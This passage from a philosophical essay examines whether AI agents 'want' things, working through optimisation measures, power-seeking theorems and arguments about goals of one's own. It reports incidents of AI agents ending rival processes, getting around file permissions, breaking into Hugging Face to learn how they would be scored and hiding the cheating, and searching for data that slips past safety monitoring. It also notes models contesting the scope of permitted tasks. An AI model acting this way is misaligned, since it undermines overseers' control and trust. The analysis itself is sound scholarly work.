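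This seems right as a point about how we use the word "want". We don't say that an employee who changes projects when the manager asks never wanted to finish the first one. But the reply doesn't answer Christiano's main point, because skill at overcoming obstacles doesn't show that a want will survive a change of instruction. The two sides were closer than their argument makes them look. One critic said that a better essay would simply point out that language-model agents already want things, and that this will become scarier as they become more competent. Kokotajlo answered that he already put it almost exactly that way.

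The more substantial disagreement is about which part of the system wants things. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, compared a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. The firm pursues a distant goal even though the employee thinks only about today's work. Training might produce a similarly short-sighted AI. If a person rates its work on a six-month project hour by hour, it may learn to want only to produce an hour's work that looks good to the rater.

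A whole that does not steer can also contain a part that does. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a steady flow and therefore a device to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level. That device corrects errors as the torpedo does, while the clock as a whole has no final state to reach. Whether "the system" wants something therefore has no definite answer until we say where the system ends.

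Greenblatt thought that the language-model agents of 2023 were reassuring because people had written the software that set their intermediate goals and could read those goals. He conceded that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Both reasons for reassurance look weaker now, because Anthropic has trained its models against destructive workarounds and has doubts about their written reasoning.

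### Why the risk may not depend on "genuine" agency

People who hold this view are usually more interested in what a system will do than in whether it deserves to be called an agent. If a process deletes a rival program's files, the rival loses them whether or not the process had intentions. Soares applied the same reasoning to people. If a system is good at overcoming obstacles in general and is pursuing something its operators don't want, operators who try to shut it down are one more obstacle. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he described human deaths as a side effect of AIs that use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, which requires neither malice nor consciousness.

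The argument also requires a second claim, that an AI may want something other than what its developers trained it to do or its users asked for. Soares said he gave even less argument for this claim than for the first. His example was human evolution. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, because wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends had much the same result. The later use of birth control showed that humans were pursuing a collection of other things. A reader doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake, since people were already trying to prevent pregnancy in antiquity. An Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes. If the reader is right, careful observers may be able to notice fairly early that the apparent goal is not the real one.

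The risk need not depend on whether an AI is a "genuine" agent, but it does depend on whether the AI can be retargeted. An order to stop is a new target for a system that adopts whatever target its latest instruction contains, but an obstacle for a system that keeps its old target. Before the order, both systems might have been equally good at getting past locks and missing files, and both would have counted as wanting the result in the behavioural sense.

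In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) adopt Soares's behavioural approach but use the word "agency" for what it describes. They say agency is not risky in itself but becomes dangerous when combined with other capabilities, such as deception or a system's awareness that it is being tested. They expect developers to keep building agentic systems whatever anyone concludes about the systems' minds, because customers will pay for an outcome, such as an optimised factory, and have less use for a tool that needs an instruction at every step.

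### How Soares has put it since

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in "Learning to Want", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their definition has hardly changed. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They add that it may or may not have human-style desires or feelings.

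The claim about how wanting arises is more modest and easier to test. In 2023, Soares treated ability without wanting as close to a contradiction. Now he and his co-author say that building AIs which can do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause" them to want things. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page about the fictional AI in their book, argues that training an AI to be effective also trains it to develop drives that might look like wanting from the outside. This moves them a little closer to Christiano, who had also emphasised training. The book covers what an AI will want in its own chapter, and the *Resources for Chapter 4* list it as a separate question.

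Critics have continued to object to the word "want". Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) objects in its title, but calls the chapter's argument subtle and grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Review Part 1*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the chapter credits a route-planning AI with wanting to reach the destination someone has entered, and dismisses this as a trick. The description is fair under the behavioural definition if the planner finds another way when a road is closed. But a passenger can replace that want by typing in a different address, a possibility Christiano had raised two years earlier.

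## The view that only optimisation is on display

Sceptics argue that software that clears obstacles is only optimising, which means that it reliably produces highly ranked results from many starting points. They can accept that a route planner steers towards whatever address the passenger enters and still hold that the passenger is the only agent in the car. Trees also optimise in this sense, and people don't usually infer that trees have intentions.

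### Systems with no separate optimiser

The sceptic's best definition of an optimising system comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. The system includes both the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised.

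One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, measures the error as (x² − 2)², and repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that reduces the error. From a guess of 1, the first step leads to 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step leads to 2.916, and the program still ends at about 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. From a guess of −1, however, his code would end at about −1.414, although Flint writes that any starting number will do.

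A team building a house is an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, since a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

A building site has obvious agents, but several of Flint's other examples have none. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. A tree grows towards its full size after losing leaves or branches, and may even sprout again from the stump. No one part of the tree is clearly doing the optimising. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of this tree. The DNA does nothing without the cell around it, and the cell depends on water and energy that the rest of the tree collects.

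Flint takes a harder case from Daniel Filan, who asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for money, since the person would earn none without it. The person and the surrounding economy together are an optimising system, but Flint thinks asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He builds on *Embedded Agency* (2019), in which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant criticise models of rational action that put the agent outside the world it acts on. Real agents are made of parts that something else can modify. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 runs were in that position, since their rivals could end their processes.

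The definition also distinguishes between two methods used in those runs. A script that repeatedly ends rival processes is a small optimising system, because the machine returns to a rival-free state however many processes the rivals start. If the script finds its targets by name, renamed processes fall outside its basin. Revoking the rivals' access is more like a bottle cap, another of Filan's examples. A cap keeps water in a bottle but can't bring back a drop that has got out, so Flint doesn't count it as an optimising system. Similarly, revoking access does nothing to remove it again if somebody restores it.

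None of this shows that AI agents lack agency. Flint compares the ball in the valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over. The system with the robot withstands more disturbances in the valley, but it is newly vulnerable to tiny changes in the robot's memory, which might disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint suggests that changes which give a system another target but leave it just as robust may point to something like the concept of an agent. He classes a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place as a goal-directed agent, and he treats such agents as a subset of optimising systems. An AI agent is much more like the robot than the tree, since changing "Rust" to "Go" in its instructions is enough to give it another target.

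### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of counting them:

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached)

Each extra bit of optimisation means that the process hit a target half the size. Suppose a software agent shares a server with a rival program, and its work could turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, ranked by how complete the agent's report is. With the rival running, the agent reaches the 256th best outcome. A quarter of all outcomes are at least that good, so this is 2 bits. With the rival gone, the agent reaches the 4th best. Only one outcome in 256 is at least that good, so this is 8 bits. Removing the rival therefore added 6 bits.

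The calculation uses only the ranking and the result, so the score would still be 6 bits if the agent had planned the removal for an hour, if the Linux out-of-memory killer had happened to pick the rival, or if an administrator had unplugged the wrong machine. A different ranking would give a different score. If the rival's owner ranks this outcome last of the 1,024, every outcome is at least as good, and the score is 0 bits.

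Yudkowsky saw that the measure would be useless if we could rank outcomes however we liked. Any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that some mind wanted exactly that string. He therefore required that positing a goal make the whole description of events shorter. We don't need a goal to describe a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is already short. Goals become useful when we can't predict the steps but can predict that the result will fall in a narrow range.

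The number of bits also depends on the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if nobody acted. If the rival is so unstable that one of the four best outcomes would happen on half of all nights anyway, reaching the fourth best counts as only 1 bit of optimisation.

Yudkowsky held that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimisation process. A commenter objected that this seemed to repeat the mistake behind p-values in statistics. The number of bits measures how rarely chance would do as well, but the likelihood ratio also depends on what an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Another commenter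 objected that the measure leaves out the number of attempts. A process that tries a million random commands until one works can get the same score as one that succeeds immediately.

### Why so many goals favour removal

The sceptic must also explain why a system with no particular interest in its rivals would remove them. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "basic drives". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives self-improvement and self-preservation as examples. Improving itself makes a system better at reaching its goal, and surviving lets it continue to pursue that goal. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help with many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A rival that uses up memory or might end the system's own processes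 is an obstacle to nearly any goal.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this mathematically. They model a world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

For example, suppose a program can either leave its rival alone, which leads to final state A, or remove the rival and then choose among final states B, C and D. Its goal assigns the values 10, 5, 3 and 1 to the four states in some order, and only the final state counts. A gets the 10 in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the best state is B, C or D, so removing the rival is optimal for three-quarters of these goals.

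The proof relies on swapping rewards. If leaving the rival alone is best for a goal, exchanging A's reward with B's produces a goal for which removing the rival is best. Each goal of the first kind therefore has a partner of the second kind, so removal must be optimal for at least half of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they show that most reward functions favour an action. In the small case, A's reward can also be exchanged with C's or D's, which gives each goal of the first kind three partners. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the bound from a half to three-quarters for the earlier paper's toy world, where an agent can enter a shutdown state or reach three other places to stay.

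The proportion of reward functions that favour an action rises with the number of options it keeps open. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies at once reaches one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's own score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million would favour immediate death.

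Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of (best total reward from s − reward of s)

Here s is a state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and subtracting the reward of s leaves out what the agent gets for being there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The state just after removal has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three, so removing the rival increases power in this sense.

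The theorem appeals to the sceptic because the tendency comes from the layout of the choices. The theorem assumes no hostility or survival instinct, and it would hold for anything that reliably picks the best available state.

### What the theorems assume

The small case depends on the assumption that removing the rival opens more final states, and Turner and colleagues did not prove that this is typical. They conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but added that they did not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers others.

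Their theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They pointed out that even superhuman learned systems are rarely optimal, although they expected the main conclusions to carry over. Counting arrangements also gives each one equal weight, but designers usually try to specify a good goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar assumption explicit by asking what a "random agent", one with a randomly generated utility function, would probably choose. The randomness represents our ignorance of an agent's final goals, but we know a good deal about the goal of a program that a company has told to publish a report. If the report appears only in state A, knowing that three in four random goals would favour B, C or D doesn't help us predict what the program will do.

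Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either agents would really go there, and we could remove the threat by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, and counting them would be a poor guide to what it does.

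The rival's case has the same weakness. Suppose that state A includes the rival's log file, which could end up with any of 100 different contents. If we count these as separate states that the program can choose among, removal leads to 3 of 103 final states and is optimal for about 3% of goals instead of 75%, although nothing important has changed on the server. We could reject this count because hardly any goal seems to be about the contents of a log file, but then we would be relying on knowledge of which goals systems actually have.

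Thorstad also calls the permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on its own values, and we can predict little about its behaviour from other arrangements of them. Those arrangements would be more informative if a slightly different training run could easily have produced one of them, but that claim needs a separate argument.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a related criticism in "Instrumental Divergence". As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices, including those that leave more choices later, but don't guarantee them. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering others may reduce one's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. A program that deletes its rival can no longer divide the work with it or use its results. If leaving the rival alone opened two final states instead of one,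 removal would be optimal for three goals in five.

These criticisms weaken the prediction that an arbitrary system will remove its rivals. Researchers have to measure whether trained models have such tendencies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional claim and tests language models on six kinds of task based on the classic drives. Another model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as instrumental. This measures how often the outputs show instrumental reasoning, and a sceptic would say that an optimiser without agency could produce such outputs.

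### The argument from equal likelihoods

The sceptic's main argument is that removing the rival helps with the task, so an agent and a mere optimiser would both tend to do it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and seeing the rival removed gives us hardly any reason to believe that the software is an agent.

If an agent would remove the rival with probability 0.8 and a mere optimiser with probability 0.75, the likelihood ratio is about 1.07. The removal would then raise a 20% chance that the program was an agent to only 21%. Comparing the mere optimiser with a program that would crash the rival only by accident, on one night in a hundred, gives a ratio of 0.75 / 0.01 = 75. The removal is therefore good evidence of steering rather than accident, but almost no evidence about whether the program is an agent.

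This reasoning is sound if the two probabilities are close, but Thorstad gives a reason to doubt that they are. Agents often have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. If an agent with scruples would remove the rival only one time in five, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.75, or about 0.27, and the removal counts against agency. Sparing the rival would count in favour of agency, with a ratio of 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2.

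The August runs contain behaviour of roughly that kind, since some agents restored their rivals' access after locking them out. The sceptic can deny that this favours agency by saying that training had added "leave the others working" to the target, so an optimiser would do the same. That may be true, but a sceptic who chooses the target after seeing the behaviour can explain anything, just as a mind that wanted exactly those 30 coin flips would explain them. The optimisation hypothesis is testable only if someone fixes the target in advance.

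### Veedrac's text predictor

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac turned the sceptical view into a warning in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). In the essay, an engineer has built a very capable language model and thinks it safe because it only predicts text. The model has no memory between queries and no wish to become better at its job. When the engineer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

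The engineer doesn't run it, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened otherwise. The programs start further programs, which query the model again. One branch begins to store its results in a database, and a copy of the model in that branch identifies the branch as better coordinated than the rest. The branch shuts down the other runs and saves their programs so that it can later check that it is preserving their intent.

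In the story, training made the model good at answering questions. Nobody trained it to shut down rivals or build agents, but a program that behaves like an agent was a good answer to the engineer's question. Veedrac's title therefore places the danger in how good the answers are, and treats agents as a tool that good answers tend to use. If the engineer forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model.

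Veedrac's story is not evidence, and Veedrac grants that the code in it might have crashed. Parts of it have become more plausible since 2022, now that an AI agent has written a "reaper" script to end its rivals' processes. But that agent was already running inside software that people had built to keep it working on a task.

The timing of the removal is a more awkward problem for the sceptic. The model that writes the first program isn't much like an agent, but it doesn't remove anything. By the time one branch shuts down the others, the swarm has a memory and monitors its own progress, and Veedrac accepts that it could count as an agent. The story therefore illustrates how an agent might arise from something that isn't one, but it doesn't illustrate removal without an agent.

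Veedrac concedes that even the first step, the model's choice to write code, contained "core shards of consequentialism", because the model took account of what the program would do. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay said more bluntly that the claim that agency is independent of optimisation power is clearly false on any reasonable definitions.

### Whether planning is enough for agency

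Opponents can build on that concession by arguing that a system has to work out what its possible actions would lead to, and choose among them, to get past an obstacle that nobody foresaw. They can add that a system that does this is already an agent. The "mere optimiser" in the sceptic's comparison would then be an agent too.

A reviewer of Flint's essay gave a version of this reply, writing that "agency = optimization + learning". An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball reaches the bottom only if it starts in the right sort of valley. The reviewer argued that without the learning requirement, the dangers of optimisation would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies. The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, since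 Flint's example of a non-agent was a tree.

The sceptic can answer that getting past new obstacles doesn't strictly require a planner. When doctors introduce a new antibiotic, some strains of bacteria may evolve enzymes that break it down. The population has then removed an obstacle that it could not have foreseen, and nothing planned the removal.

But evolution needs an enormous number of attempts, and the AI agents in Anthropic's reports did not have millions. Suppose one random change in a million would get a program past an obstacle. A blind process with ten attempts then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If a planner would succeed within ten attempts half the time, success gives a likelihood ratio of 50,000 in favour of planning. The number of bits would be the same for the blind process and the planner, so the complaint about attempts is serious.

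Language models learn from a great deal of text about system administration, where ending a stray process is a standard remedy, so a model that does this may be applying a familiar recipe rather than planning or trying things blindly. The workaround that Mythos 5 devised when it lacked permission to edit its files is better evidence of planning, because it had to fit the particular machine and delete itself afterwards. Even so, an outsider can't easily tell how much of it was new. Checking whether the network searches through possible plans might help, but that means examining causes as well as behaviour.

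The equal-likelihood argument is therefore effective against inferring agency from one removal, but much less effective against inferring it from a long record of success with unfamiliar obstacles. Such a record would be strong evidence of planning. It would also be evidence of agency if planning is enough for agency, but chess computers make that doubtful. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, countered moves that its programmers had not foreseen. Many people would call it a planner but hesitate to call it an agent, because its programmers had chosen its goal and it could not have had any other.

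## The view that agency needs goals of one's own

Deep Blue's programmers set its goal, and some writers think a machine whose goal was set by others cannot be an agent. On their view, a program that carries out an assigned task comes no closer to agency however many rivals and locks it removes.

### An argument from obedience

Enrique Fernández-Macías, who studies work and employment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville, applied this view to a real case in an article for Social Europe in September 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how their answers would be scored. People often interpret such incidents as a sign that AI systems are becoming real agents. Fernández-Macías drew the opposite conclusion, roughly as follows:

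1. Agency is "the capacity to originate own goals".
2. Anything with this capacity can refuse a task because of its own values or interests.
3. The AI agents went on pursuing their assigned tasks, although at least 30% of these were impossible to solve as instructed.
4. Real agents would have questioned such tasks and probably refused them. If they had broken out, they would have done it to be free.

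He therefore thinks the incident shows that even the most sophisticated AI agents lack agency. He doesn't find this reassuring, and compares them to Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, which he also regards as an instrument without agency.

Fernández-Macías counts going to extremes for an assigned goal as evidence against agency, whereas a sceptic about optimisation says that removing a rival is almost no evidence either way. If the sales-report program crashed the payroll system to produce a report nobody reads by nine, he would take its single-mindedness as a sign that it had no goals of its own.

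He had developed the theory in a working paper published in July, *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026). The paper divides human labour into an operational part, which is carrying out steps that someone can specify, and an agentic part, which is interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating. It argues that machines can replace only the operational part. Using the example of Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of breaking jobs into small prescribed steps, the paper suggests that employers have usually taken the judgement out of a job before mechanising it. It accepts that AI seems to be extending into the agentic part, but calls this agency simulated, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can.

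The paper's account of agentic labour doesn't quite match the article's definition of agency. The programs that broke into Hugging Face did much of what the paper calls agentic, since they interpreted their situation, though partly wrongly, and adapted and innovated. Fernández-Macías has to rely on the narrower requirement that an agent originate its goals to deny them agency, and his only test for that is refusal.

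### Goals that matter to the system itself

Two older theories explain what could make a goal a system's own. In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for being an agent. It must be an individual whose own activity separates it from its surroundings. It must regulate its exchanges with those surroundings, not merely undergo them. And it must act by norms (standards of success and failure) that arise from keeping itself going.

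A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Without food, the chemical processes that hold it together stop, so finding sugar is a success for the bacterium itself, not only by an observer's standard. A thermostat fails the third condition, because a room that stays at 15 degrees instead of 20 affects the householder but not the thermostat. The sales-report program fails it too, since it will be no worse off if the report never appears.

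Programs that defend themselves are a harder case. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents protected their own processes from rivals, but doing so also served their assigned goal. A program that kept protecting itself after its task was done would be stronger evidence of a goal of its own. A program that had to earn money to pay for the computer it runs on would also come closer to the bacterium, because it would stop running if it didn't earn enough.

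The condition seems too strict if keeping going means biological survival. A hunger striker is an agent, and so, presumably, is a honeybee that stings an intruder and dies. Barandiaran and Di Paolo later argued that habits can also give rise to norms, because a habit lasts only as long as it is exercised. This helps explain the hunger striker, whose way of life may matter more to her than survival. It also makes it less obvious that only living things can be agents.

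In the Hugging Face incident too, some of the OpenAI agents ended their own runs to produce information for the rest, and used the word "sacrifice" for it. Fernández-Macías replies that AI agents routinely start and stop copies of themselves, and that these models' training had taught them to help one another. That seems a good explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether they are agents in the sense at issue, just as explaining a honeybee's sting by its evolution doesn't settle whether the bee is one.

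Harry Frankfurt offered a different account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He imagined a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Another addict is glad to be moved by the same craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Roughly, the craving is more the second addict's own than the first's, because the second endorses it. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

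On this account, a goal can come from someone else and still become one's own. For example, a nurse may have entered the profession because her mother insisted. If she is now glad to be moved by her patients' needs, caring for them is her own goal. An AI agent could in principle endorse an assigned task in the same way, but it would need something like desires about its own desires. A message saying that it is happy to help is poor evidence of such desires, because training can produce the message without them.

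Frankfurt was describing what makes somebody a person with a will of their own, and he did not deny that wantons act, so his theory is too demanding as a test of agency in general. Gary Watson also objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants any more than the craving does.

### Acting on other people's goals

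Soldiers and employees spend much of their time on goals that other people have set, and some of them carry out absurd or harmful orders. Fernández-Macías raises this objection himself. He answers that the ability to refuse matters, whether or not someone uses it. A person who follows a bad order has to overcome their own judgement, values or discomfort, which is why we hold people responsible for what they do under instruction. He says the AI agents had nothing to overcome because they had no goals of their own that an assigned goal could conflict with.

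This answer lets soldiers count as agents, but it weakens the evidence from the incident. People who can refuse often obey. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of them went on to the highest level, though each could have stopped. If someone who can refuse obeys 65% of the time, and something that can't refuse always obeys, the likelihood ratio for a single act of obedience is 0.65. That would lower the probability that the system can refuse from 50% to about 39%.

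Hundreds of independent acts of obedience would make it extremely unlikely that the agents could refuse. But the AI agents in the incident ran on the same models and were in contact with one another, so their actions were far from independent. Fernández-Macías notes that training had also reinforced the kind of behaviour behind the break-in. Seeing a dog walk at heel after years of training is poor evidence of whether it could run off. Companies have a strong reason to train AI agents to keep working on what customers ask, which would make refusals rare whether or not the systems could refuse.

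His account of what a real agent would have done is also doubtful. The tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, but the AI agents had found a way to get the answers by cheating. A student who cheats on a badly set exam is dishonest, but we don't doubt that the student is an agent. Not every being with goals of its own would put freedom first, either. Benedictine monks, for example, promise to stay in one community for life.

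A better test case is how AI agents respond to an impossible task. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit a test that had become impossible. It couldn't leave, so it kept looking for ways to finish. The model did what Fernández-Macías expects of a real agent, at least at first. However, giving up because a task can't be done requires much less than refusing because it is wrong or unwelcome, since even a short script can exit after three failed attempts.

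### Goals with outside causes

The demand that agents originate their goals is ambiguous. If it means that the goals must have no outside causes, people don't qualify as agents. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and our parents, friends and employers shaped many of our ambitions. To choose our goals from scratch, we would need a standard to choose by, and we would need to have chosen that standard too. Galen Strawson has used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

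A weaker reading requires only that an agent can form and change its final goals through its own activity, whatever gave it that ability. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe a difference of this kind between today's AI agents and natural ones. People specify most of an AI agent's goals, leaving it free to work out sub-goals and carry out plans. Humans and other natural agents also revise their final goals, which helps them adapt when circumstances change.

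AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton note that its play improved as its developers took away human input, and that it made entirely novel moves. But it was always trying to win, and it could discover better ways to play without considering whether winning was worthwhile.

This comparison supports Fernández-Macías more than the Hugging Face incident does, because it isn't clear that the AI agents in that incident kept to their assigned goals. He says they broke out to serve an assigned goal "more perfectly", yet they cheated on the tasks and tried to hide it. If the goal was to solve the tasks as instructed, they had abandoned it; if they were after a high score, the reward itself had probably become their goal, as Paul Christiano thought might happen with trained systems. Fernández-Macías can still call that goal assigned, but he would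 then be applying the word to a goal that OpenAI may not have intended.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung distinguishes highly autonomous systems by their ability to develop behaviour and goals that their designers did not intentionally give them. Such systems can still have some innate knowledge, just as a cat is born with many dispositions but acquires new preferences during its life.

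On this standard, a training mistake could make an AI system more autonomous. We already accept this in animals. If a trainer teaches a guard dog only to bark at burglars, and it comes to hate postmen, the hatred is more the dog's own than the barking is. The same standard would favour the view that the OpenAI agents had a goal of their own, if they were pursuing the score for its own sake. If they treated the score only as a sign that they had done the assigned task well, they were still serving somebody else's goal.

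### When some refuse, and when all do

A minority of the OpenAI agents refused to join the break-in, calling it unethical and outside the scope of their task. The article reports that around 1,200 agents broke in, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the number at about 700 of some 1,200 in its investigation that August. The other 500 did not necessarily all refuse, since an agent may stay out of something without deciding against it.

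Fernández-Macías attributes the refusals to "statistical variation" rather than principle, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. He may be right, since language models choose their words partly at random. But people can also act inconsistently and have reasons each time, as when someone agrees to work late on Monday and refuses on Tuesday.

If a model refuses only some of the time, its refusals could be random or could depend on what the task involves, so we need to check which runs it refuses. Suppose a model does 200 runs, half of which include a step that would harm an outsider, and refuses ten times. If the refusals are random, about five should be in harmful runs, and the chance that all ten are is less than one in a thousand. If all ten are, the model is inconsistent, since it goes ahead with 90% of the harmful runs, but harm clearly affects whether it refuses.

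Anthropic described a case with no such mixture in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company had assigned several AI agents to search for training data likely to make a model misbehave but unlikely to alarm a human reviewer. The agents worked autonomously and shared a notebook. After three days, a human supervisor noticed their slow progress. One agent had written in the notebook that it was uncomfortable about evading safety monitoring, and its doubts had spread until all the agents refused the task.

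The episode is a problem for the argument from mixed refusals, but unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten agents each had a 2% chance per day of expressing such a doubt at random, the chance that at least one would do so over three days is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). If the rest then copied what they found in the notebook, one random doubt could have produced a unanimous refusal. Strikes also spread from one worker to another, and nobody thinks the workers who join later lack agency. But to find out whether each AI agent would refuse on its own, Anthropic would have to repeat the task without a shared notebook.

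The reason for the refusal makes it less likely that it happened purely by chance. The agents were looking for data that human reviewers could miss, and the objection was to evading monitoring. Anthropic wants its models to support human oversight, so its training may have given them a standard that conflicted with the task. If so, Fernández-Macías was wrong to say that such systems have nothing that an assigned goal could conflict with. He could still reply that the standard was Anthropic's, and that the agents were obeying an earlier instruction instead of a later one.

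The same could be said of a conscientious objector who grew up in a pacifist family. We normally think he refuses because of his own values, although he got them from his parents. To treat the AI agents differently, Fernández-Macías needs another reason to think their values are not their own. Frankfurt would ask whether they endorse the values, and Barandiaran and his co-authors would ask whether anything is at stake for the agents themselves, but we can't answer either question from the fact that the agents refuse.

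Without such an addition, the refusal test is also too easy to pass. A cash machine refuses to pay out when the account is empty, and many cars sound an alarm until the driver fastens a seat belt. Fernández-Macías excludes such machines by requiring that a refusal rest on the system's own values or interests. But the test was supposed to show whether a system has any.

But Anthropic did not want all of this behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that the company found the episode worrying and thought such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it spread. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* adds that models sometimes judged for themselves that a permitted task might cause harm and tried to negotiate its scope. They had applied a standard more widely than their developer wanted, which is some evidence of autonomy by Dung's test, even if the standard came from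 training.

The public knows about these refusals mainly from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and could not compare its description of such episodes with the AI agents' logs.

### Who is responsible

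Fernández-Macías concludes that responsibility for what AI agents do will always lie with the people who set their goals and operating parameters. He gives this as another reason not to attribute agency to these systems. If we did, we might hold them responsible instead of their makers or operators.

The worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about agency. A company accused of fraud may find it convenient to blame one employee, but that doesn't affect whether the employee committed it. If AI systems did have agency, the right response would be to stop companies from using it as an excuse.

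People can also be responsible for what other agents do. In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm an employee causes in the course of the job, although the employee is an agent and may be liable too. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, whatever the dog's goal was. OpenAI would likewise be responsible for how it tested its systems even if they were agents. Fernández-Macías says that people discovered what the OpenAI agents had been doing only after more than two months, and largely by accident. That would be a failure of supervision on any view of agency.

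Agency isn't enough for responsibility either. A toddler who pulls a vase off a shelf is pursuing a goal of her own, but we don't blame her, because she can't yet understand why she shouldn't do it or answer for having done it. An AI system could form its own goals and still not be responsible in this sense.

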